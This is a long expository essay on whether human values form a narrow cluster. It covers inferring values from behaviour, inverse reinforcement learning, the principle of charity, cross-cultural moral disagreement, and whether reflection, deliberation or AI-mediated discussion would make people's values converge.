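Boris values helping nine times as much as Anna does, but they make the same choice whatever helping costs. Carla and David value helping equally, but when it costs 1, Carla helps and David doesn't. A researcher could raise the cost until each person stopped helping, but this would reveal only the product of how much that person values helping and the other factors in the choice.

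The spread of conduct can therefore be wider or narrower than the spread of values. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition, the highest cost a person will bear is the sum of a belief and a value, so:

variance of conduct = variance of beliefs + variance of values + 2 × covariance of beliefs and values

If everyone had the same values, all the variation in conduct would come from beliefs. If the people who cared most were also the least hopeful, as with Anna and Boris, the covariance between values and hope would be negative, and conduct could look uniform even if values varied widely. Averaging over many acts removes random error but not the effect of beliefs, because pessimism can last as long as a value does. Part of the difference between Denmark and Peru in how often employees reported lost wallets could come from how likely they thought it was that an owner would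 turn up.

One solution is to give people the same belief about the chance of success. If Anna and Boris both learn that it is 0.5, their products become 0.5 and 4.5, and only Boris helps if the product must exceed 1. The dictator game similarly fixes the belief, because the giver knows that the other player will receive the money. Another solution is to ask people what they expect. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) points out that observed choices can fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, and that economists usually just assume what people expect. He recommends asking them for probabilities instead. This relies on self-report again, but people may have less reason to flatter themselves when estimating the chance of rain than when describing their own kindness.

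Researchers have had practical success in inferring goals from conduct. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields that attempt this, one in economics and one in machine learning. Both assume that people choose rationally, and in both, many different goals can explain the same choices. The largest application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh factors such as traffic, distance, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on these estimates improved route quality by 16–24%.

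*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) claims that when people choose how to treat one another, researchers can infer their values from those choices. Such methods need a model of how people choose, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites evidence that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred goals. Assuming that people choose rationally is fairly safe for a commuter who knows the roads and wants to get home, but much less safe for a man deciding whether to avenge an insult.

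### A perfect opponent of one's own goals

If people are not fully rational, an observer has to work out how they decide as well as what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this problem because AI researchers hope to build systems that learn human goals by watching human behaviour. They imagine an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation, so that further watching would add nothing. The observer then tries to divide this conduct into two parts. The *reward function* scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. The *planner* is the procedure, with all its biases and mistakes, that turns those wants into actions:

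planner(reward function) = conduct

Many pairs satisfy the equation. Suppose that a man visits his father every Sunday.

| What he wants | How he decides |
|---|---|
| To see his father | He does whatever best achieves what he wants |
| To avoid his father | He does whatever most thoroughly defeats what he wants |
| Nothing | He follows a fixed routine, whatever he wants |
| To do exactly what he does | He picks the action that he wants most at that moment |

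All four accounts predict the same visits. The routine in the third row does not depend on goals, so it would fit any other goal equally well. Conduct alone therefore does not rule out any goal.

Scientists often use Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. By this measure, the second account is almost exactly as simple as the first, although most people would dismiss it as needlessly complicated. Putting one minus sign in front of the reward function and another in front of the planner turns one account into the other, and the two signs cancel out. The third and fourth accounts are also very simple, because they add almost nothing to a bare description of what the man does.

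Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a reasonable account of a person is more complicated than these absurd ones, because it has to specify which parts of the person's conduct are mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable account would treat this as a bias and specify its strength for each kind of goods, but nobody can tell from the payments alone that they are biased.

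This part of the argument is weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. Human conduct is so complicated that the shortest full description of it might state the person's real goals and biases, just as the shortest description of the planets' paths states the laws they follow. The account in which the man wants nothing would then be slightly longer than the true one. But the account in which he wants to avoid his father would be longer by only two minus signs, which is very weak evidence about whether he loves his father.

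Two people with opposite values can act the same way if their beliefs are also opposite. Suppose Alice has a full house in poker, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he is playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and think, given the odds, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and think he has the tens because he is so confident.

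We could watch how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards. If she called only when she was going to win, we would conclude that she wants money. But this assumes that she tries to get what she wants, and the son in the second row does not. Examining her brain activity could also help, since one Alice would be calculating odds and the other would be reading Bob's face. We would still need to know which events in her brain stand for the cards and which stand for Bob.

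### Where the missing assumptions come from

People judge one another's motives every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. These assumptions, which the two researchers call *normative assumptions*, concern which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like.

Armstrong (2020) says in *Learning human preferences* that the earlier result does not justify radical scepticism. In his optimistic scenario, an observer needs only a few starting assumptions, such as that people are at least weakly rational and that the effect of irrelevant numbers on prices is a bias. The observer could then learn the rest from novels and psychology papers. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled to separate with a few examples. For instance, the moral concern with purity reuses part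 of the emotion of disgust, so an observer might struggle to tell whether someone who objects to an impure act is expressing a value or making a mistake.

Assumptions like these could settle in advance whether people's values are similar, but not all of them do. The assumption that people are weakly rational rules out the son who always defeats his own wishes, but it doesn't restrict what anyone wishes for, so it applies to both a saint and a murderer. But it can't distinguish Anna from Boris, because both are perfectly rational.

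Other assumptions do presuppose similar values. A man who buys a lottery ticket every week may overestimate his chance of winning, or he may enjoy the daydreaming and consider it worth the price. An observer who would not enjoy the daydreaming will probably assume that the man has an ordinary desire for money and call the purchase a mistake. Armstrong suggests that people interpret others largely through empathy, by projecting their own preferences and beliefs onto them. To the extent that they do, they will conclude that others share their values partly because they assumed it.

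The effect can be large. Suppose an interpreter knows the highest cost that each person will bear, and assumes that beliefs and values vary independently along normal curves on the logarithmic scale. When two people differ in their conduct, the interpreter's best estimate of how much of the difference comes from their values is:

share due to values = assumed variance of values / (assumed variance of values + assumed variance of beliefs)

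An interpreter who assumes that values account for 10% of the variance in conduct and beliefs for 90% will attribute 10% of every difference in conduct to values. One who assumes the reverse will attribute 90% to values. Both assumptions fit the conduct equally well, and more observations of the same kind could not show that either is wrong. A defender and an opponent of the narrow-cluster claim could therefore watch the same people for years and each conclude that the evidence supports their view.

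People also make different assumptions when they interpret behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choices were rational in a standard puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Agreement about someone's motives suggests that people interpret conduct in similar ways, but they may still want different things, as when people who don't love money agree that a miser does.

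### The principle of charity

Philosophers of language face a similar problem. Someone who visits a community whose language nobody has translated can observe which sentences its members accept. But whether they accept a sentence depends on both what it means and what they believe, so the visitor can't work out either from acceptance alone. Donald Davidson, building on the work of W. V. Quine, proposed the *principle of charity*, which is to interpret people so that most of what they believe is true, as far as the interpreter can tell. A translation that implies people are wrong about nearly everything is probably a bad one. Davidson regarded charity as a condition of understanding anyone at all.

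If he is right, some of the agreement researchers find between cultures comes from how they interpret people. Suppose an ethnographer hears villagers use the same word to praise food-sharing, courage and care for relatives. She will probably translate it as "good". If they had used the word for cruelty and betrayal, she would have looked for another translation, perhaps "cunning" or "fearsome". So she is unlikely to report that the villagers think cruelty is good.

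Charity can also hide smaller disagreements. Suppose she tries two translations on ten practices. She agrees with the villagers about six of them if the word means "good", and about nine if it means "customary". Charity leads her to choose "customary", so her account leaves out three of the four moral disagreements, even though those three might have been real.

The principle of charity requires interpreters to assume that they and the people they study agree on most things, but it leaves room for disagreement on particular points. Barrett and colleagues found that some societies make little or no allowance for a man who takes another person's bag by mistake, and translation did not hide this difference. Ethnographers also see what villagers teach their children and whom they punish, so they do not rely on the translation of a single word. Charity is therefore more likely to exaggerate the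 finding that every society approves of cooperation than to hide how societies rank loyalty against fairness.

Some philosophers go further and treat charity as part of what makes a belief the belief it is. *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?* (Dogramaci, 2021) applies this idea to moral disagreement. Dogramaci considers a theory from metasemantics, the study of what determines the meaning of words and thoughts. On this theory, the correct account of what people believe is the one that makes as many of their beliefs true as possible, within certain constraints.

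Dogramaci argues that two communities can seem to contradict each other about what is permissible and both be right in their own terms, because each community's practices give it a different concept of permission. In his example, an Aztec judges that it is permissible to cut out the heart of a human sacrifice, and an ancient Egyptian denies this because he thinks the heart must stay in the mummified body. Dogramaci compares these judgments to beliefs about food. The Aztecs had true beliefs about avocados and the Egyptians had true beliefs about olives, and neither was wrong about the other's diet.

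Dogramaci uses the argument to resist the sceptical worry that if moral communities all contradict one another, most of them must be wrong, and ours is probably among them. The argument does little for the narrow-cluster claim, because a theory of meaning can remove every moral contradiction between two societies without bringing their values any closer. Even if the Aztec and the Egyptian do not contradict each other, the Aztec wants the heart removed and the Egyptian wants it left in. Dogramaci sets aside such disagreements about what to do because his argument concerns only whether people's beliefs are compatible.

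A second theory, which the philosopher David Lewis pioneered, assigns people the beliefs and desires that make them as *rational* as possible, given their actions and their evidence. This could distinguish Anna from Boris, because their actions fit either combination of belief and value but their evidence may not. If both have seen attempts to help fail nine times out of ten, the rational belief is that an attempt has a 0.1 chance of success. Since Anna would give up as much as 0.9 to try to help, on this theory she must then value helping at 9, as Boris does. But if Anna is really an optimist who ignores her evidence, her true value is 1, and the theory would wrongly assign her Boris's value.

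### Holding beliefs fixed

Philosophers test whether a moral disagreement is *fundamental* by asking whether the two sides would still disagree if they had the same non-moral beliefs, such as beliefs about what causes pain, what a law would achieve or whether God exists. In the model of belief and value, the test is to set the beliefs equal and see whether any difference remains.

Many moral disagreements might not come from different basic values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of polygamy, which some societies accept and others condemn. If conditions in those societies differ, their people may share the same basic principles but reach opposite conclusions about marriage. Self-interest may also cause disagreement, since people resist moral views that would condemn what they want to do.

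The philosopher Richard Brandt tried to apply the test in the field in the 1950s. He compared the Hopi, a Native American people, with white Americans and found differences in basic moral attitudes that he did not think differences in non-moral beliefs could explain.

It is hard to show that two communities' beliefs really match. Suppose one community lets children play roughly with captured birds and another forbids it. People in both might tell a researcher that birds feel pain, but those in the first might also believe that the pain is brief, that handling animals makes children better hunters, or that the bird's spirit will be rewarded. The researcher can ask about each of these beliefs only if she thinks of it. She may never think of them all, so an apparent difference in values might come from a belief she didn't ask about. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams published a critique of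 Brandt's study in 1997.

Defenders of the narrow-cluster claim can reasonably suspect that a remaining difference comes from some undiscovered belief rather than from values. But if they can always give that reply, no fieldwork could ever count against the claim. Each plausible belief that a researcher rules out should therefore make a difference in values more likely, even if she can never rule out all of them.

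John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich have defended a more recent case. Some kinds of violence among non-Hispanic white Americans are more common in the South than in the North. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett attributed the difference to a Southern "culture of honor", which permits harsh responses to minor insults. Many of the region's early European settlers descended from herders in places such as Scotland. A herder known for violent retaliation was less likely to have his cattle stolen.

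Doris and his colleagues argue that ignorance of non-moral facts doesn't reasonably explain this difference, so the difference would plausibly persist even in ideal conditions, though they accept that this conclusion is tentative. Critics reply that few of the people concerned have tried to make their moral views systematic and coherent, and that the difference might disappear if they did. Philosophers disagree about what such reflection involves, and about whether a strong emotion such as anger at an insult distorts moral judgment or informs it.

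Northerners and Southerners may also behave differently because their circumstances differ. If a man's neighbours all think that people who ignore an insult are weak, they may well take advantage of him if he ignores one. Retaliation would then protect him where he lives, but not in a town where nobody thinks this way. Northerners and Southerners could agree on every fact about both places and want the same safety and respect, yet behave differently at home. To show a difference in terminal values, researchers would at least need to find Southerners who still approved of retaliation when it brought no advantage, and even they might be following a norm.

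The test also requires a clear line between moral and non-moral beliefs. "Insults harm people" could be a claim about what insults cause or a judgment about what counts as harm. Someone can classify it as a belief to show that values agree, or as a value to show that they differ.

### Hijackers and extra happy people

Scott Alexander takes the first approach as far as possible in his Slate Star Codex blog essay *Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental* (2018). He is answering people who think that their political opponents have alien values and that arguing with them is pointless.

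Alexander's most extreme example is the men who hijacked the planes on September 11, 2001. He thinks they may have had no values that he lacks. They may have believed that their form of Islam was literally true, that the West was destroying a uniquely beneficial way of life, and that a spectacular attack would inspire people around the world to rise up. Someone with ordinary values and these beliefs might consider the attack a justified sacrifice. Alexander does not claim to know this, and says the hijackers may equally have thought American lives were worthless. The example shows only that even mass murder does not by itself reveal a terminal value. The belief about the West is also not purely factual, because calling a way of life beneficial involves a judgment about what is good for people.

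Alexander then considers people who say outright that their values differ. Some Americans say that, on principle, their country should not spend money on foreigners, while others say that foreigners and fellow citizens deserve equal treatment. Alexander replies that almost nobody follows either principle consistently. He has never heard a believer in equal treatment seriously propose spending most of the budget of Medicaid, the health programme for poor Americans, on clinics in Africa, where the money would go further. And some opponents of foreign aid have given money after natural disasters abroad.

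On his account, people start with a jumble of reactions and later extract principles from it. He imagines two men who both care more about their wives than about strangers and both give a little to the poor in Africa. One treats his concern for his wife as an exception and concludes that everyone matters equally. The other treats his donation as the exception and concludes that those closest to us come first. The two men behave the same way, but a survey of moral principles would record them as opposites.

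Alexander also argues that political convenience can change these principles quickly. In polls on immigration, many liberals became much friendlier to immigrants within about ten years, while the conservatives' party became less friendly between 2002 and 2010. He admits that the question was partly factual, since it asked about immigrants' hard work and talents, but expects other questions to show the same shift. If so, opinions on immigration are poor evidence of lasting differences in terminal values.

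He expects that, underneath, both sides have some instinct to favour their own group and some instinct to help everyone, but he offers no measurement of either. Two people can have both instincts in very different strengths, and he accepts that values that differ only in degree are still different. His essay is therefore a better argument against dividing people into two opposed camps than for the claim that measured priorities form a narrow cluster.

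*Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) discusses a suggestion from readers that a difference in values may be a difference in the rules of thumb people use to answer hard philosophical questions, which they have to answer to decide how to act and what to punish. A rule such as "punish anyone who breaks a promise" can begin as a belief about what works and become something a person defends for its own sake. There may then be no clear answer to whether it is a belief or a value.

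Alexander gives an example of what he considers a real difference in values. He and a former girlfriend agreed on about 99% of political and social questions. But she found it self-evident that creating extra happy people, for example by increasing a population from 10,000 to 100,000, is morally good, and he found it equally self-evident that it is not. They debated this about a dozen times, came to understand each other a little better, and agreed that the problem was hard, but neither moved closer to the other's view.

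He has noticed something similar among environmentalists. He would accept the extinction of half of all species in exchange for something useful, as long as they were random snails, sponges and others nobody cared about. Some people who agree with him on every political issue that anyone debates are horrified by this.

These cases come close to passing the philosophers' test, because neither side seems to be missing a fact. The only evidence is Alexander's own account, and people can be wrong about what they value, but a view someone still holds after a dozen debates probably wasn't made up on the spot. The cases also reverse the hijacker example, in which people whose values may have been close to Alexander's acted very differently from him. He and his girlfriend would have voted the same way, although they disagreed about whether it is good in itself for more people to exist.

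A difference in values affects conduct only when someone faces a choice in which those values favor different options. Some of these choices are rare. Hardly anyone has to decide how many people should exist, for example. A researcher looking for such differences would have to ask about imaginary choices, and people have had the least practice at working out what they want in those.

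## Whether people's values converge when they learn and reflect

More debate and learning might bring people's values closer together. Alexander and his former girlfriend still disagreed about creating extra happy people after a dozen debates, but a thousand debates, or a better understanding of happiness, might have resolved the disagreement. A person's *extrapolated values* are the values they would hold if they knew the relevant facts and had reflected for as long as they wished. The claim that human values form a narrow cluster after reflection is about extrapolated values, which nobody has observed.

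### Two claims about where reflection ends

Write E(p) for the extrapolated values of a person p. On the strong version of the convergence claim, everyone's reflection ends at the same values:

E(p) = X for every living person p

On the weak version, the end points only have to overlap, so that at least one value belongs to all of them:

E(p₁) ∩ E(p₂) ∩ … ∩ E(pₙ) ≠ ∅

The weak version requires only one value that everyone would still hold after reflection, such as preventing pointless torture, so it can be true of people who agree about almost nothing else. But everyone must share that value. If it were the only shared value, and one person in a billion stopped caring about it, about eight people alive today would not share it and the overlap would be empty. The narrow-cluster claim needs something in between. Most people's extrapolated values must lie close together, and defenders of the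 claim have to say how many people and how close.

People today might also reject the values they would reach after more learning and reflection. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future people will agree about what is good, gives the example of buying a birthday present for a partner. After countless years of reflection, the buyer might conclude that the partner's interests deserve no special weight and spend the money on someone else. Few people would let that prediction change what they buy. So even if people's values would converge after reflection, the resulting values may poorly describe what people care about now.

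### How small differences might grow

In his essay *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether reflection would bring people together. He starts from a worry of Yudkowsky's, that a very powerful AI with slightly wrong goals would create a nearly worthless future, and asks whether the same reasoning applies to people. The argument runs as follows:

1. Two sets of goals can agree closely about familiar options and still disagree about unfamiliar ones.
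2. A very powerful agent searches far beyond the familiar options for whatever best satisfies its goals. The agreement may break down there, so that the best option by one set of goals is no better than a random option by the other. Yudkowsky's example is a mind that lacks only boredom, which might repeat one perfect experience forever.
3. Nothing in this reasoning restricts it to machines or to large differences.
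4. Humans have different goals. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or of ideal experiences inside a simulation, and Yudkowsky thinks that either would destroy nearly all value.
5. So unless reflection brings people very close together, one person's ideal future could be nearly worthless to another.

Carlsmith calls the assumption that reflection will make people's values converge a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He does not claim that it is false, and he expects that many people, given unlimited power, would create a future far better than a worthless one.

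One of Carlsmith's examples is the split among utilitarians. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. Suppose an average life contains 10 units of happiness and 2 of suffering. Both groups count a cure that removes one unit of suffering as an improvement of 1. But classical utilitarians count a billion extra average lives as a gain of 8 billion, while negative utilitarians count them as a loss of 2 billion. With unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would empty it of life, even though, as he notes, the two groups think in similar ways and belong to the same blogging communities.

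He also quotes Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the city and then split. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict moral rules all approve of giving to charity and condemn stealing from the poor, because they built their systems to fit the same familiar cases. Taken to extremes, utilitarianism might recommend filling the universe with rats on heroin, and the religious system might have everyone sing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. If Alexander is right, the common ranking that Schwartz and Bardi found is little evidence of where reflection would lead, because their questionnaire covers only familiar situations, where moral systems tend to agree.

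Most people don't follow a single system, though. Alexander says he intuitively wants to follow all the systems at once, so he would find either extreme repugnant. Someone like him might reflect for a very long time and still refuse to choose one.

Much depends on the second step, because imperfect agreement alone is not enough to make one person's ideal worthless to another. Suppose that two people score a million options, and that their scores follow normal curves with a correlation of 0.9 even among the most extreme options. Then, in standard deviations above the average option:

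expected score of her favourite by his values = correlation × its score by her values

Her favourite will score about 4.9 by her values and about 4.4 by his. They will probably choose different options, but each will be very pleased with the other's choice. The loss is severe only if the correlation falls sharply among extreme options. If it falls to zero, he can expect her favourite to be no better than average. Carlsmith accepts that the argument needs a fuller account of when and why this would happen.

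It is also unclear what would make people's goals converge. Someone with false beliefs about physics will build bridges that fall down, which can show them their mistake. Yudkowsky thinks nothing similar corrects an AI's goals, because many different sets of goals are internally consistent. Carlsmith asks why this would be true of AIs but not of people, who also resolve their inner conflicts in ways that depend on where they start.

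### Similar brains and moral progress

One reply is that people's brains are alike, as Yudkowsky's genetic argument implies. Carlsmith grants that humans share bodies, genes and ways of growing up that an AI lacks, but says nobody has shown that this is enough for their values to converge. The two kinds of utilitarians have all of this in common. Similar brains suggest that people's values start close together, but they don't show whether reflection narrows or widens the remaining differences.

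Another reply is that many societies have come to condemn slavery and accept equal rights for women, perhaps partly through reflection. Forethought offers other explanations. Liberal values may have spread because liberal countries happened to industrialise first and win major wars, because those values suit industrial economies, or because countries that conform find it easier to trade and avoid war. The essay's example of conformity is the Mormon Church, which had long endorsed polygamy. In 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, its president announced a revelation against the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, and their disapproval may be sincere even though the change began with outside pressure.

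The historical trend also supports convergence less than it seems to. Forethought cites the World Values Survey as evidence of a general shift towards secular and individualist values, but countries in that survey have moved apart on most of the questions with long-running data. Both can be true because countries can move in the same direction at different speeds, as Canada and Hong Kong did in their attitudes to homosexuality.

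Forethought agrees that many moral disputes come from disagreements about facts, but it expects some present agreement to disappear, because people value health and wealth partly as means to other ends. Someone who wants to maximize her pleasure and someone who wants to fulfill as many of her wishes as possible will both take medicine when they are ill. If they could redesign their lives completely, the first might choose undifferentiated bliss with hardly any wishes left, which the second would regard as a loss.

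### Trade and private wishes

People whose values diverge might still get most of what they want by trading. In Forethought's example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about littering, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering. On a larger scale, people with common-sense values might take the Milky Way and leave all the other galaxies to people who want as much total wellbeing as possible. Such deals would make divergence less harmful, but they don't support the narrow-cluster claim because they depend on people caring about different things. An observer who saw Bob recycling and Annie not littering might wrongly conclude that they had the same priorities.

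Many wishes also concern only one's own life. One person's wish to live by the sea doesn't conflict with another's wish to live in the mountains, and a rich enough world could satisfy both. Carlsmith answers that selfish people are a standard example of conflicting goals, since Bob wants things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally. Forethought adds that some selfish wishes have no limit. A person might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want more galaxies than a rival has.

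This exchange shows an ambiguity in the narrow-cluster claim. If all parents put their own children first, they share one value under one description ("one's own children") and have millions of different values under another ("Maria's children", "Ahmed's children"). A questionnaire would show perfect agreement, but the same parents would fight over food in a famine. The claim is much easier to defend under the first description, although the second predicts conflict better.

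Most people also want others to get some of what *they* want. If Anna cares about this, her ideal future includes a good life for Boris by his standards, even if their tastes differ greatly, and she would not fill the universe with something he hates. This may be the best answer to Carlsmith's argument, because people's other values could then diverge widely without making one person's ideal worthless to another. But it assumes that reflection would not weaken people's concern for one another, which is also an empirical hypothesis.

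### A basin of attraction

Forethought compares reflection to walking. Two people who leave the same spot and walk 10 metres in any direction will still be close together, but after 100 miles, a small difference in direction will have taken them far apart. On this view, people agree as much as they do partly because they have reflected so little.

Reflection might instead change people's values the way a bowl guides a marble, which rolls to the bottom wherever it starts. The starting points that lead to the same end are called a basin of attraction. If human values have a broad basin, people who begin with quite different mistakes can correct them and arrive at the same values.

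A simple model shows how much depends on this pull. Suppose that people's values lie on a line, and that each round of reflection moves everyone a fraction k of the way towards a common point and then adds an independent random movement with a variance of 1:

variance after a round = (1 − k)² × variance before + 1

| Rounds of reflection | Variance with no pull (k = 0) | Variance with a 10% pull (k = 0.1) |
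|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 20 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 110 | 5.3 |

The two populations are hard to tell apart after one round but look nothing alike after a hundred. However, the model uses a constant pull and doesn't explain where it would come from.

Wei Dai's essay *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* discusses Paul Christiano's argument that an AI that roughly understands what its overseer wants will correct its own errors, because it will also know that the overseer wants it to understand better. Dai points out that the overseer's values may be distorted too. People give too much weight to the ideology of their time. Some don't want to hear arguments against their moral beliefs, award status to those who sound certain, or choose advisers who agree with them. If there is no broad basin around human values, such people may never correct their mistakes,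 because those mistakes affect how they reflect.

A commenter replied that the basin may be wide in some dimensions and narrow in others. Someone with sound habits of thought could recover from a wrong opinion about a particular case, because good habits expose errors, including errors in the habits themselves, but someone whose habits are bad enough may never recover. If so, convergence depends most on whether people share standards for good reasoning, which value questionnaires rarely cover.

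There could also be several basins. Another commenter thought it would be astonishing if a society that changed over generations had only one stable end point, even if every step seemed reasonable to the people who took it. Several basins would make partial convergence misleading. Suppose people's values are spread evenly from 0 to 20, and everyone below 10 ends up at 5 and everyone above 10 at 15. The variance falls from 33 to 25, even though people have split into two separate camps.

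### What deliberation changes

Researchers can't observe where reflection would end, but they can observe some of its early steps. In a deliberative poll, a format political scientist James Fishkin developed, a sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts and then answers again. Participants often change their opinions, but a change in the average answer doesn't show convergence. If half the participants start at 3 and half at 7, and everyone moves up by one point, the average rises but the variance is still 4. If the two halves move to 4 and 6 instead, the average stays the same but the variance falls to 1.

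Answers can become less spread out even if people's values haven't converged. People who had been guessing may come to understand the question, so their answers contain less random error. If the variance of people's real views is 1 and learning reduces the error variance from 0.5 to 0.2, the total variance falls by a fifth although nobody's real view has changed. Participants may also be correcting beliefs about what a policy would do, or giving in to a confident member of the group. A deliberative poll would be better evidence about values if researchers measured those beliefs separately and asked participants again in private, months after the event.

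*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2024 experiment with the Habermas Machine, a system of language models for finding common ground. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the winning drafts. Members rank these and criticise the top-ranked one, and the system revises it. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

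Groups were less divided on the issue afterwards. Participants also endorsed the system's statements more than those of human mediators, and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that over 56% preferred them. That preference is evidence that the statements were well drafted, not that participants agreed on the issue. Two people can endorse the sentence "young people deserve a voice, but maturity matters" and still vote on opposite sides. The fall in division is more relevant because it suggests that some people changed their minds.

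Participants wrote their opinions separately, which should reduce the social pressure people feel when they meet in person. But each member could still learn roughly what the others thought from the group statement. If people only moved towards their own group's average, each group would become more united, but the groups would stay as far apart as before. Tessler and colleagues report that in a demographically representative British sample, different groups shifted in the same direction on certain topics. At first sight this is evidence that people responded to reasons, since the groups did not confer with one another.

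Conformity can also produce this pattern. Suppose that 70% of the population favours a proposal and that researchers assign people at random to groups of five. About 84% of the groups will have a majority in favour, so if everyone drifts towards their group's majority, most groups will shift in the same direction. The same system also drafted every group's statements, so any slant in its drafts would push all the groups the same way. However, the statements it wrote after receiving the criticisms gave minority views more than their proportional weight, which makes majority pressure alone a less complete explanation.

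The system's purpose also limits what the result can show about reflection. It selects the statements that people are most likely to accept together and passes over those that would expose a disagreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. Volpe argues that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the system is named after, did not think deliberation should aim at consensus.

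### Stories about becoming wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to map which values people consider wiser than others. They recruited 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three scenarios and discussed with a chatbot how an AI should respond to it. In one scenario, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks for advice.

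The researchers define a value as a set of things a person attends to when choosing, not merely as a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the intimacy counts as a value. When participants offered slogans such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about choices they had made themselves and what they had attended to. In 97% of cases, it produced a short description of a value, which the participant could edit.

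Participants then read stories about a fictional person who moved from one value to another, and said whether the person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows. It contained only one small loop, in which following the arrows leads back to the starting value. About 89% of participants thought the graph was fair even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest.

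This is some evidence that Americans with different politics can recognise the same changes as improvements. But the researchers had a language model, GPT-4, write the stories, and they instructed it to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants may have agreed because they had all read the same persuasive story. The researchers acknowledge that the model could bias the results. They could test for this by showing other participants an equally persuasive story in which the person changes in the opposite direction. If majorities approved of that change too, the arrows would reflect how the stories were told.

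The graph also leaves out much of what people disagree about. The interview replaces slogans with personal values, and the researchers treat many conflicts as disagreements about which value suits which situation. They omitted the conflicts they could not resolve, about 4% of cases. The graph's 100 arrows can connect at most 2.8% of the 3,570 possible pairs among its 85 values.

Participants answered individually online, so pressure from a group in the room can't explain their agreement. But they were judging whether a fictional person had become wiser, which people can agree on without changing their own values, and the graph doesn't record whether participants' values changed. Klingefjord and colleagues also report that 70% of participants learned something about other people's values and 75% gained respect for the others, but people can do both without coming to share those values.

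### Philosophers who have heard the arguments

Professional philosophers have spent years reflecting and know many of the same arguments. Yet in the PhilPapers surveys of 2009 and 2020, none of the three main theories of ethics had the support of most of them. These theories are consequentialism, which holds that only outcomes matter; deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even if they have better outcomes; and virtue ethics, which starts from good character. If knowledge and reflection reliably produced agreement within a career, we would expect philosophers to agree more than they do.

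A defender of convergence can reply that these are disagreements about theory. A consequentialist and a deontologist may both be honest, generous and fond of their children, and disagree only about why honesty matters. The profession also rewards original positions, which encourages disagreement. Finally, a philosopher's career allows far less reflection than the definition of extrapolated values requires.

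The first reply explains a good deal, but Alexander's train-line analogy raises a problem for it. Differences between theories that hardly matter in ordinary life would lead to very different conduct if philosophers could act on their theories without limit. Students may also conform to their teachers' views, which could keep rival camps alive even if the arguments favoured one of them. But such conformity would make any consensus among philosophers suspect too. The surveys are evidence against quick convergence, but they leave open whether philosophers would converge eventually.

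### The procedure and the order of arguments

Reflection can also lead the same person to different views, depending on the order in which she hears the same arguments. Suppose her view is at 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. One good argument supports a view of 7 and another supports a view of 1, and she accepts an argument's conclusion only if it is within three points of her current view. If she hears the argument for 7 first, she moves to 7 and then rejects the argument for 1 because its conclusion now seems absurd to her. If she hears the argument for 1 first, she ends at 1.

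If researchers give everyone the same arguments in the same order, they may create agreement that would disappear under another order. They can randomise the order, but it is harder to randomise the choices people make when they reflect. Forethought lists several of these choices: how people resolve contradictions between their values, how much weight they give intuitions compared with simple principles, and how far they are willing to move from their original views. People who choose differently may reach different values without making a mistake. Even if two people both became classical utilitarians, Forethought sees no reason to expect them to agree on which experiences are best, unless some objective moral truth guides them both.

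Both sides can also accept almost any result from a short experiment. Those who expect eventual divergence agree that many disputes come from factual errors, so they would also predict that people move closer together while correcting them. If people remain divided after an afternoon of discussion, those who expect convergence can say that people needed more time. To tell the two views apart, researchers would need to follow people after they had settled the easy factual questions, and nobody knows how long settling them takes.

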